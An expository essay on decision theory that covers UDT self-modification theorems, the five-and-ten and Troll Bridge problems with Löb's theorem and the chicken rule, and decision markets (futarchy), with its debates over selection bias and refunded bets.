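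UDT 1.0 does make separate decisions, and it can have a reason to interfere with them. An agent that expects to press red in the next round would gladly rewrite itself to press green. Demski and his co-authors first rule this out by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its acts also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. They admit that this comes close to assuming that the agent approves of its own decisions. Their third theorem has more detailed assumptions:

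- A self-modifying act changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't install another self-modifying act.
- Such an act is worth the same as an outwardly identical pretence, on the supposition that the agent's policy already contains the response that the act would have installed.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which acts this will lead to.
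- The agent is certain that the response UDT 1.0 picks for one observation is the same one it would pick if it chose the responses to two observations jointly.
- Supposing only that its second response will be whatever the joint choice picks, the agent expects to do at least as well as if it knew the best pair of responses.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Self-modification could at most get the agent the value of the best pair of responses. But the agent already expects its later self to give the second response in that pair, so it can get the same value by giving the first response now.

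The agent in this theorem trusts a later decision without being able to predict it, as an agent with limited computing power would have to. The last assumption makes this somewhat less of an achievement, however. Demski and his co-authors compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe all the proofs as sketches, and the limits on self-modification are severe. The theorems also use the agent's original probabilities to evaluate everything, so the agent in Lizard World, if it met the assumptions, would not want to change itself either.

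## Five-and-ten and Troll Bridge: proofs about one's own action

UDT compares the policy an agent follows with policies it doesn't follow. If the agent is a deterministic program, only one of those policies is logically possible, and an agent that can read its own code may be able to prove which one. It then has to work out what would happen if it did something it has proved it won't do. EDT fails here because the act has probability zero, which makes the conditional probability in its formula 0/0. An agent that relies on logical proofs gets an answer, but possibly an absurd one. If an absurd answer makes the agent reject a good option, the agent never takes that option, so nothing resolves its estimate of that option or corrects the mistake.

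*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It should obviously take the $10.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Let A be the agent's act and U the payoff in dollars. Each is the output of a program, and the agent has the code of both programs. The program for U returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10.

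The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers, so PA can prove facts about what A and U will be. For each option a, the agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

A = a → U = u

The agent records the first payoff u it finds for each option, then takes the option with the highest recorded payoff. Two such sentences, A = 5 → U = 5 and A = 10 → U = 10, follow directly from the code of U. If the agent finds these first, it takes the $10.

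The problem arises because, in logic, X → Y ("if X then Y") is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the $5, then A = 10 → U = 0 and A = 10 → U = 1,000,000 are both true. A proof that gives an option a low payoff only because the agent doesn't take it is a *spurious proof*. Demski and Garrabrant use the broader term *spurious counterfactual* for the same mistake in agents that don't rely on proofs.

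Löb's theorem shows that the agent can find a spurious proof against taking the $10 without first settling on the $5.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem says that if PA proves that □P implies P, then PA proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it also proves. This is surprising because □P → P seems to express only a harmless trust in PA's proofs. Suppose P is a contradiction, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, or that it proves no contradiction. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

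The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to □L → P. Suppose PA proves □P → P. The following argument can then be carried out within PA. If L is provable, then so is □L → P. When a sentence is provable, PA can also prove that it is, so □L is provable too. Therefore P is provable, and P follows by our supposition. This shows □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, which means it also proves □L, and therefore P.

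The theorem can also be useful. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to build programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

### How the agent comes to take $5

Let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)

PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent records a payoff of 5 for the $5 note and 0 for the $10 note.
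3. The agent takes the option with the higher recorded payoff, so A = 5.
4. By the code of U, U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
5. Since A = 5, it is false that A = 10, so the second half of P is true as well.
6. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true.

Line 6 is □P → P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes P true. Like the self-fulfilling belief that made UDT 1.0 press the red button, P is a fixed point, and thinking longer won't lead the agent away from it.

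Line 2 needs an extra assumption. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, so the agent records 0 for the $10 note only if it finds the spurious proof first. PA must also be able to prove that the agent searches in this order, since the argument takes place within PA. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, marks the corresponding steps in his derivation and notes that they can't work for every search order. If they did, an agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

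Demski and Garrabrant avoid the question of order by using a lopsided agent, which they admit is slightly cheating. The agent takes the $5 if it finds any proof that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. An honest proof never stops this agent's search, so line 2 holds as long as the search runs long enough.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by Vladimir Slepnev, gives a less contrived case in which the assumption about order also holds. Option 1 pays 5 and option 2 pays 10. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes the option it shows to be best. Q looks only for a proof of the sentence "if A = 1 then U = 5, and if A ≠ 1 then U is at most 5". If this sentence is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent takes option 1, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable,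 so the agent gets 5. Checking the proof doesn't help the agent, because the proof is valid.

Slepnev points out that a programmer could build such an agent by accident. An agent that looks for short proofs first takes the $10 in the original problem, because the honest proofs are very short. But if the part of U that pays 10 also contains a long, pointless calculation, an honest proof has to work through it and a spurious proof doesn't, so the spurious proof may be shorter. If the calculation led to a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might choose correctly because of the same spurious proof.

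### People and uncertainty

People have no difficulty taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows she will take it and wonders what would happen if she took the $5. She might think, "I'd have to be blind!" This prediction is strange but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The formal agent makes an equally strange prediction about the $10, and that prediction keeps it taking the $5.

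An agent can still have this problem even if it is never quite certain of its own action. A program can know its code perfectly without knowing that its hardware will work. This doubt gives the untaken option a positive probability but doesn't make the agent's predictions about that option sensible. Suppose an agent is confident that it will take the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because a damaged agent would make many other mistakes. If this is its only reason for going left, it has made the same error as the agent that takes the $5.

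In a LessWrong discussion of *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant responds with another example to a proposal that an agent should always leave a tiny probability of acting otherwise. Two agents with identical code each face the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Each agent ignores proofs about its own act but can use proofs about its twin. If it takes the $5 whenever its proofs give conflicting payoffs, Löb's theorem gives it a proof that the twin takes the $5. Taking the $10 then appears to earn nothing, although each agent would get $10 if both took it.

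### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, proposed in 2011 that the agent should refuse to let PA predict which options it will reject. Under his *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it won't take an option immediately takes that option. Slepnev used the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where the agent works as follows:

1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some option a, take a.
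2. Otherwise, for each option a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the option with the highest payoff found.

Suppose that PA proved A = 10 → U = 0. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10, and the payoff can't be both 0 and 10, so PA would prove A ≠ 10. By step 1, the agent would then take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. This can't happen if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10. Slepnev shows in the same way that the agent takes one box in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs the agent's own program.

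If PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat in step 1. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Demski and his co-authors wanted to prove this kind of stability for UDT.

Step 1 also requires unlimited computing power. To get past it, the agent must establish that no proof of A ≠ a exists, but a search through infinitely many proofs never ends. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. No real computer could do this for every program. A program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one will stop only if there is a proof, so the agent can use the oracle to learn whether a proof exists. Limiting the length of the proofs would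 make the search finite, but Slepnev objects that any particular limit is arbitrary, since nothing in the decision problem determines it.

### When an agent needs the rule

Benson-Tilsen works out when the chicken rule is necessary for a simple class of agents that have a halting oracle but no explicit chicken step. For each option, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the option yields.

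If the agent records a wrong payoff for some option, PA proves both that payoff and the true one, so PA also proves that the agent won't take the option. PA then proves every payoff for that option, and the agent records whichever comes first on its list. So the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first one listed.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent's list starts with 0 for the $10 note and 5 for the $5 note. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and takes the $5. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent won't take the $10. If the list for the $10 had started with 10, a proof that the agent won't take the $10 would have made the agent record 10 and take it, and the argument would have failed.

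An agent that doesn't know the true payoffs in advance can't tell which list is safe. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only order guaranteed to lead to the best option starts with the highest possible payoff for every option. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because the agent assigns the highest payoff to any option it can prove it won't take. He concludes that agents of this kind must "play chicken", either through an explicit step or the order of their search.

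An agent doesn't need a separate chicken step if its method of comparing payoffs serves the same purpose. One such agent considers the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first option that PA proves would yield the payoff it is considering. If PA proved that this agent wouldn't take the $10, PA would also prove that taking the $10 would yield the highest payoff, and the agent would have reason to take it.

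*Provability logic* gives us a way to calculate what such an agent does without having an oracle ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a modal logic for studying what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains the method with an agent that takes option 1 if PA proves that option 1 pays 10, in a world where option 1 does pay 10 and option 2 pays 5. Let a mean "the agent takes option 1" and w mean "the payoff is 10". The two programs become

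w ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → w)

Substituting the first line into the second gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so a is true and the agent takes option 1. PA can also prove that the agent takes option 1, so in this example the agent can know its own action without harm.

More generally, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution whenever every reference to the agent's act in the agent's description lies inside a □. An ordinary computer can find and check the solution in finite time. While testing a program that does this, two researchers found a mistake in a proof they had done by hand about a predictor that fills the box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. The corrected result was that the agent takes whichever option its program names as the default. In such cases the computer predicts an agent that has an oracle, but it doesn't replace the oracle.

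The chicken rule is less reliable for an agent without an oracle. The argument for the rule requires that an agent that proves two statements also proves whatever follows from them. Garrabrant points out that a real theorem-prover might fail to prove "I take the $5" and yet prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The longer sentence wouldn't trigger the chicken rule, but it could still complete a spurious proof through Löb's theorem.

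### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule makes the agent vulnerable to a different Löbian argument, which Sam Eisenstat discovered. In the version in *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will destroy it if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. More precisely, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it collapses is worth −10.

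The agent considers payoffs from best to worst, and at each payoff it considers crossing before staying. It takes the first option for which PA proves the payoff. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". PA can argue as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
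4. Either of these conflicts with C, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA therefore proves "if the agent crosses, then U = 10", because the condition is false. PA can also prove that this proof exists and that the agent crosses whenever such a proof exists. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
6. By lines 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Dropping the assumption in line 2, we get C. So if PA proves C, then C is true.

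By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. It also proves that staying has utility 0. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove a higher utility for crossing, so the agent stays.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* noticed that the original write-up applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The argument above avoids this problem by including the crossing in C and dropping the assumption before applying the theorem.

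The chicken rule causes the problem through its effect on the agent's beliefs about options it rejects. PA can't rule out its own inconsistency, so its axioms allow scenarios in which "PA proves a contradiction" is true. The agent's beliefs about a rejected option may come entirely from such scenarios, in which it takes the option because PA "proves" that it won't. The rule is harmless in the five-and-ten problem because the $10 has the same payoff in every scenario. Eisenstat's troll makes the payoff depend on whether PA is inconsistent, the one feature that distinguishes those scenarios from reality.

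An agent that can use the consistency of PA as an extra axiom proves that crossing this troll's bridge yields 10, so it crosses. But the enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, so a troll that destroys the bridge if the enlarged theory is inconsistent will stop the agent again.

### Sound reasoning or a bad counterfactual?

*Troll Bridge* accepts that refusing to cross makes sense, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic. The paper objects to the agent's reason for refusing. We would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would collapse. It also seems to reason as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

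Defenders of the agent think its reasoning looks strange only because the Löbian proof is hard to follow. In one commenter's simpler version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would collapse and it had better not cross.

This argument matches Eisenstat's original version of the problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where staying yields 5, and crossing yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Suppose it crosses. Then PA proves that crossing yields 10, and also that the agent, having found this proof, crosses. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness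 theorem, PA is therefore inconsistent, and the payoff is 0.

Eisenstat accepts the logic but says the reasoning is "causally backwards". The proof search causes the crossing, but the argument runs from the crossing back to what the search must have found. CDT forbids such inferences when evaluating an act. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect a collapse. One commenter thinks this counterfactual is correct for the observer but wrong for the agent, which should consider only the effects of crossing.

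*Troll Bridge* compares the agent with an EDT agent that refuses to smoke because smoking is evidence of a gene for cancer. Inconsistent logic corresponds to the gene because it would cause both the crossing and the disaster. The comparison works because a proof-based agent evaluates an act as EDT does, by adding the act to what it already knows and seeing what follows. Someone who accepts EDT's advice about smoking therefore has less reason to object when the agent refuses to cross.

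The next disagreement is over whether the argument is circular. In one example, a chess player could win in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only bad players put their queens in danger and that a bad player would bungle the next three moves, so she should not try. *Troll Bridge* first offered this as an example of the agent's mistake. After some argument, its author conceded that a move that already looks foolish can be good evidence of foolish moves to come. He now objects only when the player thinks the move is foolish just because she expects to play badly after making it.

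It is hard to say whether the proof-based agent is like that player. It has an independent reason for caution, because it never takes risks and can't prove the bridge is safe. The author grants that this might make its reasoning sane, and he bases more of his case on a probabilistic version of the problem, where the agent could cross as a calculated risk.

Critics have also questioned the troll. The proof assumes that the agent crosses only when it has proved something good about crossing. If the last line of the agent's program told it to cross whenever the search found nothing, crossing would no longer be a sign of inconsistency. *Troll Bridge* replies that the troll could then destroy the bridge whenever the agent reaches that line. This answers the technical point but shows that the troll has to be tailored to the agent. A proponent of proof-based decision theory can accept that the agent's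 act settles whether PA is consistent, at least in the sense that matters to its decision, and call the problem unfair. *Troll Bridge* agrees that the case against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable to think that the act settles this.

### Agents that can't search forever

Another objection is that the Löbian proof needs an agent with unlimited time. If □ means "provable in PA", a real agent may not have found the proof, so it might cross because it thinks the bridge is probably safe. If □ means "found by the agent's search", the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the search finds only finitely many proofs and so is weaker than PA.

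*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) answers part of this objection with a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs. The objection still has some force, because a limited agent won't necessarily find the relevant proof. *Troll Bridge* accepts that the argument needs extra assumptions about the proof search.

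Eisenstat shows that a limit on proof length needn't help in his version. If the agent considers only proofs up to length n, the length of the proof that crossing leads to disaster grows roughly with the logarithm of n, so for large n the proof fits within the limit. The agent can't find a proof that crossing yields 10, because it would then cross. PA can prove that crossing yields 10 by tracing the agent's computation and confirming that it stays, but that proof is too long for the agent to find. If n were too small for the agent to find either proof, it might avoid the absurd belief that crossing leads to disaster, but it would still stay by default.

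An agent that weighs probabilities might do better by stopping its search before it finds the proof. One commenter suggested letting the agent stop thinking about a topic, or return to its earlier beliefs if the topic turns out to be dangerous. The reply was that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before it had thought long enough to have reliable beliefs about anything. It would also need to know which thoughts to avoid without having them. UDT agents had the same difficulty deciding which facts to use.

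### What an account of logical counterfactuals would have to do

Both problems would disappear if the agent had a better way to work out what would happen if its program returned something else. This would be a *logical counterfactual*, a statement about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. Philosophers' usual account of counterfactuals, which considers possible worlds similar to ours except that the condition holds, doesn't work here because a deterministic program given the same input returns the same output in every possible world. Demski and Garrabrant say this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals. Ordinary logic doesn't help either, because assuming that the program returns a different output leads to a contradiction, from which everything follows.

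One approach is to look for a feature that distinguishes spurious conditionals from genuine ones. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed that "if X then Y" is spurious when it is easier to prove that X is false, or that Y is true, than to prove the conditional directly. Slepnev replied that one can alter a formal system to make chosen proofs longer, so whether the agent acts correctly would depend on irrelevant details of the system. Garrabrant similarly conjectured that Y is a counterfactual consequence of X if PA has a short proof that X implies Y and only much longer proofs, or none, that X implies not-Y. Eisenstat invented Troll Bridge to refute this conjecture. When the agent's proof search is limited, PA has a short proof that crossing leads to disaster and only long proofs that it yields 10, so the conjecture counts disaster as the consequence of crossing, which he thinks is wrong.

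Another approach is to replace the agent and ask what payoff a program that always takes the $10 would get in its place. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this gives correct answers when the payoff depends only on the act. But he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves, as a player facing her twin in a prisoner's dilemma must. If we replace only one copy, we get CDT's advice to defect. To replace them all, we first have to find them, and they aren't labelled in the world's code. Demski and Garrabrant observe that anyone who describes a problem from outside has already solved most of it by separating the agent from the rest of the world.

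Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests cutting the links between an act and logical facts, as CDT cuts the links between an act and its causes. He says there is no good logical equivalent of CDT's procedure yet. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals as a major open problem.

These failures show fairly clearly what a satisfactory account would need. Under such an account, taking the $10 note should be worth $10 even if the agent can prove that it takes the $5, regardless of the order in which it finds proofs. When the agent supposes that its program returns a different output, the outputs of its copies and any accurate predictions of it should change too, since otherwise it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But unrelated facts, such as the consistency of arithmetic, should stay the same. The agent also has to be able to apply the account without someone outside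 the problem telling it which parts of the world are copies of it.

*Troll Bridge* accepts that any agent whose expectations respect everything it can prove will refuse to cross. An agent that crosses must therefore be willing, at least in principle, to expect a payoff that contradicts one of its own proofs. A commenter worried that an agent willing to ignore conclusive evidence in this case couldn't be trusted in others. The author replied that expectations only have to match what happens when the agent actually takes the option, so an agent that had safely crossed many such bridges would have good grounds to expect a payoff of 10. He also allows that the problem may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail it. He thinks dropping the chicken rule would be worse, because the spurious proofs it blocks are much more common than situations like Troll Bridge.

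## Decision markets: bets cancelled unless the option is chosen

An agent that rejects an option never finds out whether its estimate of that option was right. In a decision market, a group chooses by letting people bet on the results of each option, and the organiser refunds bets on the options the group rejects. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, soon coined the name *futarchy* for a form of government based on them. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and bets on that measure would determine which policies to adopt.

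### One market for each option

Suppose a company's board is considering whether to dismiss its chief executive. It opens two markets on what the company's share price will be in a year. Bets in one market stand only if the board dismisses her, and bets in the other only if it keeps her. Once the board has decided, it refunds everyone in the market for the rejected option. The board may treat the prices as advice, or commit in advance to choosing the option with the higher price.

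Each of these bets is a conditional contract. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson builds one from two simpler tickets. A "troop ticket" pays $1 if the United States moves its troops, and a "war ticket" pays $1 if it moves its troops and a war follows. If people exchange one war ticket for 0.3 of a troop ticket, they estimate a 30% chance of war if the troops move. If the troops stay, both tickets are worthless, so the exchange costs nobody anything.

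Without conditional contracts, observers have to infer conditional estimates from other prices. *from prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) compares changes in the odds that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, would drop out with changes in the odds of a Democratic win. It infers that he was reducing the party's chances by about 10 percentage points. This assumes that the news behind those changes mainly affected whether he would drop out and didn't separately affect the party's chances. Conditional contracts would make the inference unnecessary, but a conditional price still isn't an estimate of what the decision would cause.

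### What a trader pays for

Let x be the price of a contract and v the amount it pays if the organiser chooses the option. Otherwise, the trader gets x back. Her expected profit is

P(chosen) × [E(v | chosen) − x]

where E(v | chosen) is the expected payment given that the organiser chooses the option. She breaks even when x equals E(v | chosen), so that is what the contract is worth to her. What the option would have paid in the cases where the organiser rejects it makes no difference, because she gets a refund in all of them.

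EDT values acts in the same way. If traders had to choose for someone facing Newcomb's boxes, the two contracts would trade near EDT's values of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Even traders who accept causal decision theory would expect to break even at these prices, because bets on the option not chosen are refunded.

An example with two coins shows how this can lead to a bad choice. An organiser will flip one coin and wants it to land heads, and each contract pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 55% of the time. Coin B has a 40% chance of being biased to land heads 95% of the time and a 60% chance of being biased to land heads 10% of the time, so its average is 44%. At noon, the organiser provisionally picks the coin with the higher price. She has a 50% chance of learning B's bias later in the day. If she learns it, she will flip whichever coin is better. If not,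 she will flip her provisional pick.

Suppose traders expect B to have the higher price at noon. The organiser will then flip B after good news, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and also if there is no news, which has a probability of 0.5. In total, she flips B with probability 0.7. A contract on B is therefore worth

(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.44) / 0.7 ≈ $0.586

A contract on A is worth $0.55, so B has the higher price, as the traders expected. If they had expected A to be ahead, they would have thought the organiser would flip B only after good news. A contract on B would then have been worth $0.95, and B would still have been ahead. In the only fixed point, the organiser provisionally picks B.

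When no news comes, she flips a coin with a 44% chance of heads instead of one with a 55% chance. Her overall chance of heads is 57.5%, but it would have been 63% if she had provisionally picked A. None of the traders has made a mistake. A trader who sold contracts on B at $0.50, knowing that B lands heads only 44% of the time on average, would lose about $0.06 on each contract.

### Dynomight's objection

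The blogger Dynomight has argued since 2022 that cancelling one of the markets distorts the bids, so that prices reflect correlations instead of the effects of decisions. Suppose a company's chief executive is slightly worse than her likely replacement, but the chair of the board is rumoured to hate her and want to destroy her wealth. If the chair fires her, the rumour is more likely to be true, and the chair may then damage the company. The contract on firing her can therefore have the lower price even though firing her would, by itself, raise the share price.

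Dynomight thinks that letting the prices alone determine the decision, so that the chair's motives play no part, would also fail. Suppose you believe a bent coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, and the organiser will flip it only if the contract closes above $0.50. Other traders may know more than you do. If the price closes above $0.50, they probably have evidence that heads is more likely than you thought. If it doesn't, you get your money back, so you should bid more than $0.40.

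Commenters replied that this reasoning works only for traders whose own bids don't affect the decision. A trader who accidentally pushes the price from $0.40 to $0.51 just before the market closes can't take the new price as a sign that somebody knows something, so she should sell. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knew she was making the final bid would bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

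Dynomight also claims to have proved that no change to the payments would solve the problem. The claim covers any payment rule based on what the trader paid, the closing price and the result, as long as she gets a refund whenever the closing price is below some threshold. For example, two traders might both think that a refund is 50% likely and that the coin will land heads 70% of the time if there is no refund. If there is a refund, one thinks the coin would land heads 10% of the time and the other thinks 50%, so their overall estimates are 40% and 60%. If they also agree about the closing price, any given bid has the same expected profit for both, so no payment rule can induce each to bid her own estimate.

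This proof is sound, but an organiser who only needs the best option to have the highest price can tolerate inaccurate prices. One commenter argued that competition between traders would usually give the best option the highest price. The proof also assumes that a low price guarantees a refund, so it doesn't cover an organiser who sometimes chooses a low-priced option at random.

### The test on Manifold

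Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. In Dynomight's description of the design, which Hanson quotes, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Twenty-four hours before the markets closed, Bailey would reveal which kind coin B was. Bailey would then flip the coin whose market had the higher price and cancel the other market.

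A contract paying $1 if coin B landed heads was worth almost $1, even though B had a 59% chance of heads and the other coin had a 60% chance. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, it would not be chosen, and its buyers would get refunds. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, traders quickly pushed B up to 90%. Another user set up more markets on the two coins to try to correct this, but the gap remained.

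The test confirmed Dynomight's prediction about prices before the news. It didn't show the market choosing the wrong coin, because traders would know what kind of coin B was before the close. Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices reflected causation. The newsletter compares the set-up to gerrymandering, which exploits a weakness of elections without showing that they are useless. It also describes a contest in which Manifold's traders used conditional prices to choose their moves in rock-paper-scissors. They beat a single opponent 4–3, though the newsletter's author doesn't consider this a meaningful test.

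Dynomight then designed a version in which the bias could last until the markets close. Each day, the organiser draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets immediately, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The markets are therefore equally likely to close before or after the news. By the same calculation as for the noon market, B is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about $0.74, until the news comes. If the markets close first, the organiser flips the worse coin, though it is worse by only one percentage point.

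### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that both of Dynomight's designs produce badly biased prices and that taking those prices at face value would be a mistake. He calls the problem *decision selection bias* and says he has discussed it since 1999. It arises when traders set prices, new information then appears, and somebody uses that information to decide. He thinks organisers can usually avoid this by letting people who share the decision-makers' information trade, and by announcing the decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about later news.

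If the time of the decision is uncertain, Hanson would hold a separate market just before each moment when the organiser might act, with waiting as one of the options. In the noon example, flipping A immediately is worth $0.55, flipping B $0.44, and waiting $0.63. The organiser therefore waits and, if no news comes, chooses A based on the next market. This solves the problem as long as nothing relevant can happen after the prices are set and before the organiser acts.

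Hanson also thinks the bias is rare. His post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows exactly what its company's shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while speculators know only the range of possibilities. To simplify his example, suppose that the shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses her, and either $140 or $50, with equal probability, if it keeps her. Keeping her is worth $95 on average, so dismissal is the better choice given what the speculators know. But the board will keep her only if the shares would be worth $140, so the contract on keeping her is priced at $140. Hanson says he designed the case to be as bad as possible and that the prices mislead in few of the variations he plots. The plots show that the bias needs particular conditions, but they don't show how often real decisions meet those conditions.

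Some cryptocurrency projects adopt a proposal if their token trades at a higher price in the market conditional on the proposal passing than in the market conditional on it failing. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can deliberately raise the price in the first market without adding matching value to the token, and concludes that human reviewers still need to screen proposals.

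### The bronze bull

Rasmont's *Futarchy is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* (2026) argues that traders can produce the bias by themselves, even when prices alone determine the decision. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would waste money, but traders may think that a market would approve it only when the economy is strong.

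Suppose welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the statue reduces it by 5 in either case. Traders believe the market will approve the statue 80% of the time in good times and 20% of the time in bad times. Approval is then a sign of good times and rejection a sign of bad ones, so the contracts are worth

approve: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85

reject: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60

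The contract on approval is worth 25 more, although the statue makes everyone worse off. By similar reasoning, the market could reject a useful bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. Economists call this a *sunspot equilibrium*, in which an irrelevant event matters because people share the belief that it does. Rasmont thinks such beliefs would last because they are useful to traders. A trader with private news about the economy can put all her money on the contract that her news makes more likely to stand, without tying up half of it in a bet that the organiser will probably cancel.

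However, Rasmont's model takes the 80% and 20% as given. If approval always had the higher price, the statue would be built in bad times too, and approval would no longer be a sign of good times. A rich trader might also change the decision. Suppose approval is ahead at 85 to 60 just before the close, and she accepts that good times are 80% likely. Rejecting the statue would then leave expected welfare at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If she can push the contract on rejection just above 85, she pays less than 90 for contracts worth 90, and if she fails, she gets her money back. Rasmont's argument is therefore strongest when no single trader has enough money or confidence to change the decision.

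There is little evidence from real organisations. In the mid-2000s Ford ran markets on whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. The economists Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that low and middling prices were far too high given how the contracts were recorded as settling. Rasmont suspects selection bias, since a decision to test an odd feature would suggest that managers knew something good about it. But Ford later told the economists that it hadn't shown some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those contracts instead of settling them at zero. The apparent overpricing may therefore be partly an error in the records.

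### When honest reports pay

Hanson has long suggested making some decisions at random. In a 2006 article he imagined an organiser who rolls two dice and, if both show one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Contracts that count only when the coin is tossed would measure the effect of the change. More recently he proposed randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise be adopted on the basis of market prices, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He admits that the prices for adopting a change could still be biased.

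A reader asked whether the contracts would have to stand only when the decision was random, and it seems they would. If a proposal has an even chance of acceptance, random rejections make up less than 5% of all rejections, so ordinary rejections still mostly determine the price. Rasmont makes the same point about tossing a coin for 5% of all decisions. In the bronze bull example, those coin tosses would cut the advantage of approval from 25 to 23.5. The organiser would have to decide more than 83% of decisions by coin toss before the contract on rejection had the higher price.

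A more effective method changes the payments as well. It comes from research on *scoring rules*, which pay forecasters according to their accuracy. In one kind of market, traders take turns revising a published estimate, and each earns $100 multiplied by the amount by which she reduces its squared error. If the true probability is p, moving the estimate from q to r earns her, on average,

$100 × [(q − p)² − (r − p)²]

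She does best by setting r equal to p, as long as the organiser will certainly test the estimate.

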